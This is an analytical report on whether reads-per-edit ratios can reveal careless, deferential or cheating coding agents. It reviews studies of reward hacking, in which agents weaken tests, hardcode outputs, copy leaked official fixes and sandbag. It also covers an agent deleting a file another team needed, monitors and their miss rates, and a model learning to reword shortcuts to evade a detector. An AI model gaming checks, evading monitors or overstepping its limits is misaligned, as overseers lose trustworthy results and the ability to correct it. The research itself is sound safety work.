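An agent might sensibly read less when it is given a diagnosis than when it isn't. But it doesn't know whether the diagnosis is correct, so its first calls should be similar either way. Once it finds evidence against a wrong diagnosis, its calls should differ from those it would make with a correct one. If they never do, the agent is either not looking for such evidence or ignoring it.

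A test could run one model many times on a task that includes a wrong diagnosis. If a low ratio is a sign of deference, the runs with fewer investigative calls before the first edit should edit the blamed code more often. If opening the evidence against the diagnosis predicts those edits much better, the ratio adds little. Reliably detecting a difference between edit rates of 50 and 60 percent would take about 390 runs in each group, and more if runs on the same task tend to have similar outcomes. The results would also separate accepting the diagnosis without checking it from agreeing to please, since some agents would open the evidence against it and edit the blamed code anyway.

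### The case for relying on the user

Users often know more than the agent, and an agent that checked everything they said would waste their time. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take. Sessions in which the user seemed at least moderately expert reached verified success 28 to 33 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for novices. This gap may overstate the value of users' knowledge, because Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. Claude based its expertise rating partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so users whose claims turned out to be wrong probably received lower ratings.

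Advice from bug reporters usually helps agents too. According to *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), agents solved fewer tasks when researchers removed suggested fixes from bug reports, and fewer still when they also removed clues about the bug's location. With both removed, agents took more steps before attempting a fix, and each attempt cost more. The longer search would have raised their investigation-to-action ratios even though they solved fewer tasks.

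Under the value-of-information rule, a claim from a user who is nearly always right may not be worth checking. But the agent has more reason to rely on a user's decisions than on their factual claims. A user who wants the shop to show tax on a separate line is deciding what the program should do, so the agent has nothing to verify. If the user blames `add_tax` for a bug, that is a claim about the code, which the agent can test with a single call.

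## Reward hacking: cheating with little investigation and with much

An agent can investigate the task, for example by checking a user's claim, but it can also investigate how its work will be graded and use what it learns to get a high score without doing the task. This kind of reward hacking can take a lot of investigation. Other kinds take almost none, so a cheating agent's investigation-to-action ratio may be high or low.

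### Cheats that need few reads and cheats that need many

Suppose that a booking program rejects February 29 because its leap-year rule is wrong. Four agents get rid of the reported failure, each with a single edit:

| What the agent does | Searches and reads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the date code and two files that use it, then corrects the rule | 3 | 3 |
| Reads the date code, then adds an exception for the one date in the report | 1 | 1 |
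| Reads the date code and its test, then weakens the test | 2 | 2 |
| Hunts for the official fix, then copies it | 12 | 12 |

Only the first agent did the task, and its ratio lies between those of the agents that cheated. An honest agent with a harder bug might also make 12 searches and reads. The last agent may even be following the value-of-information rule, since finding the hidden answer can be worth more than understanding the code if only the score matters.

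Real shortcuts vary in the same way. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks in which they could skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby data, or tamper with a function used in grading. Skipping a step removes calls from the log, while looking through nearby data for the answer adds them.

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,632 runs in which three models cheated on command-line tasks. In 2,243 of them, the agent's program passed the tests but did no real work. In 1,071, the agent made up the expected output, and in 529 it read the answers or the grading code. A run can belong to several categories. These categories don't determine the ratio of investigation to action, because an agent may study the tests closely before it writes a program that does nothing but pass them.

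*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di et al., 2026) describes two runs on a task to identify which billing records belong to the same customer. Both agents got full marks, but one worked out the matches from the records, while the other found the hidden answers online and converted them to the required format.

Cheating also tends to start too late for measures of an agent's opening steps to catch it. Zheng and colleagues hand-labeled 456 runs, and 314 contained cheating or an attempt at it. The median first attempt came 60 percent of the way through the run, usually after legitimate work. The first edit in a cheating run would therefore often be part of that legitimate work, although some agents began looking for opportunities to cheat early.

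Reading can also lead an agent to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which saw a record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent went on to cheat. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had earlier seen an empty record. If an agent uses a tool to open a record that shows an accepted cheat, the call raises the agent's investigation-to-action ratio and makes it more likely to cheat.

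### FrogNano's cheating attempts

Kim and colleagues searched for cheating by FrogNano, their small coding model, which could run any shell command and use the internet. A program first searched the model's commands, edits and closing claims for suspicious patterns, such as reading the project's history or changing a test. The patterns were deliberately broad and matched 546 of 2,499 runs. Language models then judged each of those runs against the official fix and the list of hidden test files. They confirmed cheating in 31 runs, or 5.7 percent of the 546.

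Most of the false alarms came from ordinary debugging. Programmers often consult a project's history of changes to find out when a fault appeared and what the code looked like before. But a benchmark task starts from an old version of the project, and the stored history may also contain later changes, including the official fix. The commands for looking up an old change, which is normal work, can be almost identical to those for looking up the fix, which is cheating.

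The judge's instructions therefore rely mainly on dates, because a change made before the task's starting point cannot reveal a hidden answer. Numbers are less reliable because the Django tasks and the project's change descriptions use different numbering systems, so an old change can have a higher number than the task.

Edits to tests are also hard to judge. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the official fix removed an error message, so an agent was right to rewrite the test that expected the error. In tasks from the documentation tool Sphinx, about 200 of 220 submitted changes contained identical edits to configuration files. Those edits were in place before the agent started.

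Counting calls cannot reveal any of these distinctions, because reading an old change and reading the official fix both count as investigation, while correcting a test and weakening one both count as state changes.

The 31 confirmed runs are 1.2 percent of the 2,499, but Kim and colleagues also give attempt rates of 2.5 and 3.07 percent without explaining the difference. The 1.2 and 3.07 percent rates probably describe different batches, because 3.07 percent matches 46 of 1,500 runs and they tested the final model three times on 500 tasks, whereas 2,499 is one short of five runs per task. The judging may also have differed. The confirmed rate is between about 1 and 3 percent, and the true rate may be higher because runs that the rules did not flag were never sent to the judge.

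Kim and colleagues state that the scaffold and the grading system blocked every attempt. That is plausible for the most common type, in which the agent weakened a test that the grader then replaced with the original. But it conflicts with a case in their appendix that they call "confirmed effective". On a Django task, the agent looked up an old change in the project's history, which was legitimate. It then downloaded the official fix from the internet, submitted essentially the same change and received full reward.

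Kim and colleagues call the behavior "effective" if it could plausibly have changed the score, so the agent might have solved the task without the download. Still, nothing blocked the attempt. Even if all 46 attempts had turned a failure into a success, FrogNano's overall success rate of 61.5 percent would be only about 3 points too high.

### What a judge can tell from actions alone

Kim and colleagues' judge read what the suspicious commands did, which a ratio ignores. Bercovich and colleagues tested how well a judge can detect cheating when it sees the agent's actions but not its reasoning. They had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each run looked, on a scale from 0 to 1. It rated three versions of the cheating runs and compared them with 2,352 honest runs:

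| Version of the cheating runs | AUC | Caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and actions | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of cheating | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and results only | 0.92 | 44% |

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the judge gives a random cheating run a higher score than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the last column, Bercovich and colleagues set the score threshold so that the judge would flag 5 percent of the honest runs, or about 118. At that threshold, the judge caught about 2,990 of the 3,632 cheating runs when it saw the full reasoning, but only about 1,600 when it saw just the actions and results.

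The AUC falls much less than the detection rate because near misses still count toward it. A cheating run that looks more suspicious than 90 percent of honest runs is ranked correctly in nine out of ten comparisons with them. But the monitor misses that run because its score is below the threshold, which only the top 5 percent of honest runs exceed.

Reasoning helps partly because it often includes an explanation of the model's shortcut. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that 72 percent of cheating episodes in Thaman's benchmark included an explicit rationale.

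The results for actions alone may not carry over to ordinary use. Bercovich and colleagues told agents to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended, but took the honest runs from agents without that instruction. The honest runs also have the same average score, 0.1777, in all three comparisons, so the judge apparently always saw them with their reasoning intact. A monitor whose logs never include reasoning would have to distinguish cheating from honest runs when both lack it, which could be easier or harder.

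In BenchShield, a judge did far worse even though it saw the agent's full log. Zheng and colleagues gave a model the task description, the log and the score, and asked whether the agent had cheated. The model was right 36.4 percent of the time. By majority vote over three trials, it missed 65 percent of the cheating runs and flagged 62.5 percent of the honest ones. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 40 cheating and 40 honest runs, where guessing would be right half the time.

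Zheng and colleagues conclude that the log alone does not contain enough information, but a lack of information should produce results near 50 percent. This judge was right only about 36 percent of the time, so something about the sample probably misled it. For example, an honest agent may discuss a flaw in the grading without using it, while a cheating agent's log may look like normal work. Chance could also explain part of the shortfall, because the runs came from only 26 tasks.

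The gap between the two studies is more likely to come from the choice of runs than from the difference between AUC and accuracy. The difference in metrics cannot explain why the judge flagged cheating runs much more often than honest ones in Terminal Wrench, even without the reasoning, but flagged honest runs more often in BenchShield. The cheating runs in Terminal Wrench were successful cheats by agents that had been told to cheat. A model also did much of the labeling, so the collection probably favors cheats that a model can recognize. In BenchShield, people labeled the runs using records from outside the log, and failed attempts counted as cheating.

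*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also found that a model judge detected cheating very well in unambiguous cases. The researchers gave agents programming problems in a setting that made cheating easy, and hidden tests added little to what the judge caught.

Zheng and colleagues got much better results by recording what happened outside the agent's log, such as which files reached the grader and where the score came from. With these records, their system gave a verdict in 126 of 144 cases and was right in 96 percent of those. Counting the other 18 as failures lowers the figure to 84 percent. The cases also differed from the runs in the log-only test, so the extra records don't account for all of the improvement from 36 to 96 percent.

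Records of which files an agent used can reveal cheating that a count of reads would hide. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) log the files that agents open and change during machine-learning tasks to check, among other kinds of cheating, whether they train a model on data reserved for the final test. A single read of that data can matter more than a hundred reads of other files.

### One cheating command among hundreds

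A monitor that flags a run as suspicious still has to find the commands involved in cheating. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with HackBench, a set of 169 long runs in which agents did machine-learning research. The median run has 264 commands, only one of which is part of a cheat. The monitor reads the whole run and lists the commands it classifies as cheating.

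Claude Opus 5 did best among eight models, averaging 69.7 percent precision, 72.6 percent recall and an F1 score of 64.9 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall was nearly as high, at 68.6 percent, but only 54.8 percent of the commands it listed were correct. Every run in HackBench contains a cheat, so these scores do not measure how often the monitors would accuse an honest agent.

Only 41 of the runs contain cheats that agents carried out themselves. For each of the other 128, Li and colleagues had a model insert cheating commands into a real log and adjust the later results to match. The correct answers are therefore known, but inserted cheats may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

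HackBench also shows that a cheat may change the ratio very little. In a log with 200 investigative calls and 64 state-changing ones, inserting one cheating edit lowers the ratio from 3.13 to 3.08, well within the normal variation between runs. Some cheats are much larger, up to 383 commands in one run, and could shift the ratio noticeably in either direction.

### Cheating rates by model

The security startup Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for current models in December 2026. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and it runs each variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). The table gives the rates for eight of the 20 models. Four of these rates come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and the other four from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше,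 ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios and may differ greatly elsewhere. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. With the ordinary instructions, models cheated in 37.1 percent of the successful runs, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. Earlier audits of the benchmark Cybench had found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs.

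The strictest warning in the instructions cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the systems that ran the test. Both involve looking for the answer, so an investigation-to-action ratio might not have shown this shift.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of cheating rates with investigation-to-action ratios. Gray Swan reports the share of runs with cheating but doesn't count reads and edits. A researcher could make the comparison using MALT, a dataset of agent logs from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR labeled 10,919 logs and released 7,179 of them (METR, 2025). Some of the agents had been prompted to misbehave, so the researcher would need to analyze those runs separately.

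*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) may be a better starting point. Efroni planted shortcuts in command-line tasks so that a program could detect their use, and released all the logs. Researchers could compare honest and cheating attempts at the same task without relying on a judge's opinion.

A study would have to separate the kinds of cheating, because averaging them together could hide how much each differs from honest work. In the leap-year example, the agent that added an exception has a ratio of 1 and the agent that copied the official fix has a ratio of 12. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives about 3.5, close to the honest agent's 3.

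### Cheating, carelessness and withheld effort

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with a score, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Faisal describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

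An agent that deletes a file another team is using could be cheating or careless, depending on what it knew. If it never checked whether anyone needed the file, it was careless. If it checked, learned that the other team was using the file and deleted it anyway to reach its target, it cheated. The cheating agent would have a higher investigation-to-action ratio than the careless one because it checked, even though it did the damage knowingly.

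An agent may also sandbag, which means doing poor work on purpose without trying to raise its score. Such an agent isn't careless, because it knows its work falls short. It might skip the reading the task needs, or read everything and then submit a fix it knows is wrong, so its ratio could be low or high. METR collected examples of sandbagging and reward hacking for MALT, so researchers could compare the ratios for each.

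## Using the ratio as an alarm or as a target

Misbehaving agents can have low or high ratios, but the ratio might still help a user decide which runs to inspect. How well this alarm works depends on how strongly the ratio correlates with failure in today's agents. A developer could also reward agents for keeping the ratio high, but using it as a target changes how they behave, and the ratio may then no longer correlate with failure.

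### How much one run's ratio reveals

In the CoderForge-Preview logs, the run with a high ratio of edits to file views was the passing run in 42.3 percent of informative pairs and the failing run in the other 57.7 percent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the matched odds ratio:

57.7 / 42.3 ≈ 1.36.

On a given task, the odds of failure are about 1.36 times as high for a run with many edits per view as for a run with few. Suppose runs with few edits per view fail 42 percent of the time, which is odds of 0.42/0.58 ≈ 0.72. Multiplying by 1.36 gives odds of about 0.98 for runs with many edits per view, or about a 50 percent chance of failure.

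An alarm based on this ratio would therefore raise the user's estimate from 42% to 50%, which will rarely change what the user should do. If an unnoticed failure wastes 20 minutes and a review always catches it, reviewing a run saves an average of 0.42 × 20 = 8.4 minutes without an alarm and 0.50 × 20 = 10 minutes with one. The alarm therefore matters only when a review takes between 8.4 and 10 minutes. If reviews are shorter than that, the user should review every run, and if they are longer, none.

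Several weak signals could add up to a strong one if they were independent. Eight signals of this strength, all pointing to failure, would then raise the chance of failure from 42 to about 90 percent. But signals from one log are seldom independent. A run with many edits per view will usually also have an early first edit and a low read share, so counting all three as separate signals would exaggerate the evidence.

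### Alarms for rare misconduct

An alarm's usefulness also depends on how common the misconduct is. The judge in Terminal Wrench, given only the actions, flagged 44 percent of cheating runs and 5 percent of honest runs. A ratio would probably do worse, since the judge had access to what each command did. The table applies the judge's figures to 10,000 runs at four of the cheating rates that Gray Swan measured.

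| Runs with cheating | Cheating runs caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 35 | 496 | 7% |
| 4.1% | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| 18.6% | 818 | 407 | 67% |
| 50.9% | 2,240 | 246 | 90% |

Depending on the model, the share of the monitor's alarms that are correct ranges from nearly none to nearly all. For half of its alarms to be correct at the lowest cheating rate, the monitor would have to keep catching 44 percent of the cheating while flagging only about one honest run in 280. These calculations are illustrative, because the judge's figures and the cheating rates come from different tasks and models. A model that rarely cheats may also cheat in ways that are harder to spot.

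The alarm is still somewhat useful even though only about 7 percent of flagged runs involve cheating. A flagged run is about eight times as likely to involve cheating as a run picked at random, so a reviewer with limited time should start with the flagged runs. Stopping every flagged run automatically would be much harder to justify, because it would end 496 runs without cheating to catch 35 with it.

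### Changes in the average

Averages over many runs are far more precise than the ratio of a single run. Suppose that the logarithm of the ratio varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8. A 10 percent fall in the ratio changes its logarithm by only 0.105, which nobody could notice in one run. With 5,000 runs before the change and 5,000 after it, the standard error of the difference is

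0.8 × √(1/5000 + 1/5000) = 0.016,

so the fall is more than six times the standard error and is almost certainly real.

Knowing that the average fell does not reveal why, as the dispute over Claude Code's reads per edit illustrates. The agent may have become hasty, but users may also have brought it different work, or the scaffold may have changed. The changelog that Anthropic (2026) publishes for Claude Code includes several changes from one month that could affect a count of reads without any change in how careful the agent is:

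| Date in 2026 | Change | Likely effect on the number of reads in the main log |
|---|---|---|
| October 9 | One Read call can return a very large text file, which previously took several | Fewer reads |
| October 14 | Claude Code summarizes long conversations that the user leaves idle for about 54 minutes | More rereading of files |
| October 16 | More kinds of session can delegate work to a copy of the agent by default | Fewer reads |
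| November 3 | Rereading an unchanged file returns its text instead of a short notice | Could go either way |

A ratio computed from tool names can depend on the user's operating system. On Windows, Anthropic gives Claude Code dedicated search tools by default, while on macOS and Linux the agent searches through Bash. Two people on different systems could therefore give the same model the same task and get different ratios.

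An analyst should compare runs only with earlier runs by the same model, in the same scaffold, on the same type of task. A change in the mix of tasks can lower the average ratio by itself. If an agent typically makes six reads per edit when fixing bugs and two when adding features, an even mix has a geometric mean of √(6 × 2) ≈ 3.5. If feature work grows to 80 percent of runs, the mean drops to 2.5, although the agent's behavior on each type of task has not changed. The analyst can correct for this by averaging each type separately and combining the averages in the original proportions, which gives 3.5 again.

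### A simple control chart

Once the comparison is fair, the analyst needs a rule for deciding which changes deserve attention. Factories use control charts for this, which the statistician Walter Shewhart devised in 1924. A control chart plots a measurement over time and marks two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the measurement's normal average. A point outside the limits is a signal to look for a cause.

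For example, a team might calculate the average logarithm of the ratio every week for one model's bug fixes. Over 20 ordinary weeks, the average corresponds to a ratio of 4.0, and the weekly logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.12. The limits are

4.0 × e^(±3 × 0.12), or about 2.8 and 5.7.

A weekly ratio of 3.2 is unremarkable, but 2.6 is low enough to investigate. If the weekly values follow a normal distribution, an unchanged agent will cross a limit about once in 370 weeks. A team with 20 charts, one for each combination of five models and four types of task, should still expect a false alarm about every four months.

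The standard deviation has to be calculated from the variation between weeks, not from the number of calls. With 20,000 reads and 5,000 edits in a week, the formula for independent calls gives a standard error of 0.016, which would put the limits at 3.8 and 4.2. The ratio would keep crossing those limits because of ordinary differences between one week's bugs and the next.

These charts react slowly to gradual declines. A common extra rule triggers an alarm when eight points in a row fall on the same side of the average, which happens by chance in one out of 128 sets of eight. But a gradual decline during the 20 baseline weeks would be included in the chart's normal range.

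The larger problem is that coding agents rarely stay the same for 20 weeks. Anthropic's changelog has entries for five days between November 3 and November 10, 2026. A team can handle this by running a fixed set of tasks on the old and new versions whenever the software changes. If the ratio on those tasks drops from 4.0 to 3.5, the team can shift the chart's limits by the same proportion. The fixed tasks also show whether the new version fails more often, which the ratio alone doesn't show. Each update requires two sets of runs, so most teams would probably do this only for new models and major releases.

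### What happens when reads earn a reward

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but his observation, now called Goodhart's law, applies to almost any measure that becomes a target. An investigation-to-action ratio is especially vulnerable because the agent makes every call counted in it.

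In the value-of-information example, the agent's edit has a 0.7 probability of being right if it reads no files first, and 0.9, 0.94 or 0.96 if it reads one, two or three relevant files. If a mistake wastes 20 minutes and each read takes one, the agent's best ratio is 1, meaning one read per edit.

Now suppose a developer wants a more careful agent and adds a reward worth 1.5 minutes for each read, up to 50 reads. Each read now gains the agent at least half a minute, whatever the file contains. Training will therefore favor an agent that reads all three relevant files and then 47 irrelevant ones, which raises the ratio to 50. Reading the two extra relevant files makes the edit safer, but this saves only 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 minutes on average, and the 49 extra reads take 49 minutes.

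Setting the reward below the time a read takes discourages the agent from opening irrelevant files, but it may still gain by rereading short ones. With a reward of half a minute, the agent loses half a minute by opening an irrelevant file and gains 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3 minutes by opening the second relevant file. If it can reread a short file in six seconds, or 0.1 minutes, it gains more by doing that, 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 minutes. With a limit of 50 rewarded reads, the best policy is then to read one relevant file and reread a short one 49 times. The ratio is 50 again, and this time the probability of a correct edit is still 0.9.

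In general, padding pays whenever

b > d,

where b is the reward for a read and d is the cost of the cheapest call that counts as one. A reward small enough to avoid padding would here have to be below 0.1 minutes, too little to make the agent open the second file.

The reward also makes the ratio uninformative. Without the reward, the agent's ratio would rise from 1 to 3 if a mistake wasted 1,000 minutes instead of 20, but with the reward it is 50 in both cases.

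An agent can also raise its ratio without any extra reads. Replacing a whole passage in one call instead of changing four lines separately quadruples the ratio. Padding doesn't require training either. Gupta and colleagues found that a target in the instructions led some models to make empty calls.

### Search agents that ignore their results

Training can also produce padding when no part of the reward counts calls. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied agents that answer questions by searching the web and other collections of text. Developers often train such agents with the reward

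R = λR_format + (1 − λ)R_answer,

where R_format measures whether the tool calls are well formed, R_answer measures whether the final answer is right, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither part depends on whether the agent used what it found. An agent that already knows the answer can therefore earn the full reward with searches that contribute nothing. Ma and colleagues call this tool-call hacking: the agent scores well, but its reasoning does not depend on the results of its calls.

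They looked for tool-call hacking in DeepResearcher, an existing search agent that they retrained with additional tools. Web searches, which return titles and short extracts, made up 94.6 percent of its tool calls, and only 3.2 percent opened a page. This is weak evidence of tool-call hacking, because an agent that relies on one tool may still use everything the tool returns.

In a second, more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher's next thought was that it had found the information, and it moved on to its next question. Ma and colleagues report that this pattern was consistent, but they give only one example and no rate.

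Their remedy gives each retrieved passage an identifier. After each call, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the passages that helped. During training, a program replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures how much the agent's probability of answering "yes, helpful" changes. If the probability is q with the real passages and q′ with the substitutes, the reward is

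q − q′.

An agent whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6, while one that stays at 0.9 earns nothing. If the agent answered "no", the program inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise in the probability. The agent also earns rewards for valid citations and for its final answer. The reward for the answer depends mainly on agreement with the cited evidence at first, and mainly on correctness later.

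On seven sets of questions, this agent beat the retrained DeepResearcher by 4.2 to 10.6 percentage points when a language model graded the answers, and by 0.6 to 7.6 points on a stricter score based on matching words. Adding an irrelevant tool also affected this agent less, lowering its score on a set of biomedical questions from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

However, better answers do not prove that the agent had stopped making useless calls. The reward depends on what the agent states about a passage, so that statement may also become a target. An agent could learn to recognize relevant passages and cite them correctly, yet still answer from memory. A stronger test would be to change a fact in the evidence and check whether the final answer changes with it.

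Ma and colleagues leave out coding tools because the effects of those tools are easier to observe. The effect of a failed test run is easier to observe, but reading a source file is much more like reading a search result. The log records that the agent received the text, but not whether the text affected the edit.

Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, reward agents for individual tool calls but not for the number of calls they make. They train agents to answer questions about images by cropping the images and searching for information. For each training question, a teacher model lists the pieces of evidence that the agent needs. The agent earns credit for seeking a listed piece and for stating it correctly after the call. It loses credit for calls that match nothing on the list and for seeking the same piece twice.

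Under this scheme, padding lowers the reward. If a question needs two pieces of evidence and the penalty weight is 0.2, an agent that gets both in two calls scores 1. Adding three irrelevant calls would reduce the score by 3 × 0.2/2, to 0.7. The trained model averaged 70.3 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 68.3 percent for the next-best agent of its kind.

This reward's weakness is that an agent often can't know in advance which calls will be necessary. In a coding task, it is sensible to check whether a second file uses a function, even if the answer is no, but the reward would discourage that check unless the teacher had listed it.

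### Penalizing what a detector flags

Instead of rewarding good signs, a developer can penalize bad ones. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, tested this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, on programming problems. The instructions permitted shortcuts such as writing in the expected outputs, so that there would be plenty of cheating to detect. The reward was

R − λψ,

where R is 1 if the solution passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails, ψ is a detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

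Without a penalty, 82 to 91 percent of the trained model's passing solutions involved cheating. Jiang and colleagues then penalized cheating using a detector that reads the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while writing its code. With strong penalties (λ of 2 or 10), the share of cheating fell to between 1 and 5 percent. Honest passing solutions rose from 5–8 percent of attempts to 27–32 percent, so cheating did not fall merely because the model stopped passing.

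Weak penalties worked badly even though the detector was accurate. When λ was 0.5, a successful cheat that the detector caught still earned 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and an honest failure earned 0. Cheating therefore remained the better choice whenever the model could not solve the problem, and 81 percent of passing solutions cheated.

The type of detector also made a large difference. A detector based on word statistics distinguished cheating from honest solutions very well at first, with an AUC of 0.96. When its score became a strong penalty, the model learned to word its shortcuts differently. By step 240 of training, the AUC had fallen to 0.14, so the detector usually rated cheating solutions as less suspicious than honest ones. Cheating returned to 46 percent of passing solutions in training.

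A detector can withstand this pressure without reading internal states. One that used features of both the code's structure and its fixed values held cheating to 1.2 percent over the same 240 steps. With the fixed-value features alone, cheating had already reached 10.5 percent by step 120. The detectors that withstood the pressure seem to measure things that, unlike wording, are hard to change without giving up the shortcut.

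The investigation-to-action ratio is more like wording, because an agent can raise it by rereading a file and then make the same careless edit. A penalty on low ratios would probably fail in the same way. Jiang and colleagues did not test a ratio, though, and even their best results come from at most 360 steps of training on small models. They caution that stronger models, or models trained for longer, might evade the better detectors too.

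### Requiring a read before every edit

Some scaffolds enforce investigation directly by blocking edits to files the agent has not read. This stops the agent from changing a file based only on what it assumes the file contains. The rule adds no work for an agent that was going to read the file anyway.

But one read permits any number of later edits to the same file, so an agent can comply with the rule while keeping a read-to-edit ratio far below 1. In Rhizome Lab's session, where the ratio was 0.65, the nine refusals amounted to only 0.7 percent of the agent's 1,243 edits and whole-file writes. The model may have read some files just to comply with the rule, so the number of refusals doesn't show how much reading the rule caused.

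A required read can easily become a formality. An agent that has already decided on an edit can respond to a refusal by opening the file and submitting the same edit again. This raises its ratio without changing its decision. Logs record both the refused edit and the one that follows the read, so comparing them shows how often this happens. If the two are identical in nearly every case, the reads are having little effect. A few changed edits could still justify the rule if they prevented serious damage.

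Anthropic has loosened the rule in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026), an agent no longer needs a separate read if it has viewed the file with `grep`, a command that prints the lines matching a search. A search that prints one line of a 2,000-line file can therefore satisfy the rule. But a Read call does not count if it returns only the first part of a file because the file is too long.

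Anthropic's current documentation allows newer models to edit a file they haven't read, if they have the Read tool and could open the file without asking the user for permission. Claude Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and older models must still read the file first. Every model must quote exactly the text it wants to replace, and that text must appear only once in the file unless the agent asks to replace every copy.

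Unlike a rule that requires a prior read, the quotation check can catch an agent that opened the file an hour ago and misremembers it. But an agent can quote a line correctly and still misunderstand it. If it changes `timeout = 30` to `timeout = 60` to allow a full minute, the edit will succeed even if a comment two lines above gives the unit as hours.

The exemption for newer models also affects any measure of unread edits. In the same version of Claude Code, Opus 4.6 cannot use the Edit tool on a file it has never viewed, while a newer model often can. A higher share of unread edits from the newer model could therefore be due only to the different rule.

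### What the safeguards cost

The best way to tell useful reads from padding is to change the evidence and see whether the action changes. In the invoice example, a researcher could restart the run just before the agent reads `billing.py` and swap in a version of the file that already rounds correctly. An agent that uses what it reads should no longer edit the rounding. The researcher has to save the state of the whole project and rerun the agent many times, because agents vary from run to run. If the agent drops the edit in 20 percent of reruns with the original file and 60 percent with the altered one, it takes roughly 20 reruns with each version to detect the difference reliably. That is practical for studying an agent's habits, but not for checking every read in daily use.

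Ma and colleagues' version takes much less computation. It tests only one step per run and needs only part of an extra pass through the model, because the program can reuse its computations for everything before the altered text. Testing two steps per run made training more stable and improved the final result, but took more computation. Long and colleagues' method needs a list of necessary evidence for every training task and a model to judge each call, but it needs neither after training.

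Developers can also keep the ratio out of training and use it only for monitoring. Jiang and colleagues' results support this approach. They ran the internal-state detector without using its score as a penalty, and it still flagged 96 percent of the shortcuts while the model was learning to evade the word-statistics detector. Developers who do this lose a direct way of correcting the behavior they observe. They also have to avoid putting indirect pressure on the ratio. A developer who trains 20 versions of an agent and releases the one with the highest ratio is selecting for the ratio, even if no version was rewarded for it.

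A change in the ratio is easier to interpret alongside outcomes. If reads per edit fall and the failure rate stays the same, the agent may have become more efficient. If failures rise as well, the fall is a reason to look for carelessness. But reliably detecting an increase in the failure rate from 10 to 12 percent requires about 3,800 runs both before and after the change, and each run has to be checked for success. Hidden tests do this with little effort on benchmarks, while ordinary work may need human reviewers or a long wait for bugs to appear. Outcome checks can also become targets, and some agents tamper with tests to pass them.

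Reviewing runs by hand is the most flexible safeguard, because a person can recognize a problem that no one thought to measure. The time needed to confirm each case depends heavily on how common the problem is. Suppose a review takes 10 minutes and reviewers read every run flagged by the monitor with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. They spend about 11 minutes per confirmed case when half of all runs involve cheating, and two and a half hours when 0.8 percent do.

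Reviewers who read only flagged runs will never learn what the monitor misses, so they also need to read a random sample of the unflagged runs. At the 0.8 percent rate, about 45 cheating runs remain among the 9,469 unflagged runs. Finding one of them takes about 210 reviews on average, or 35 hours.
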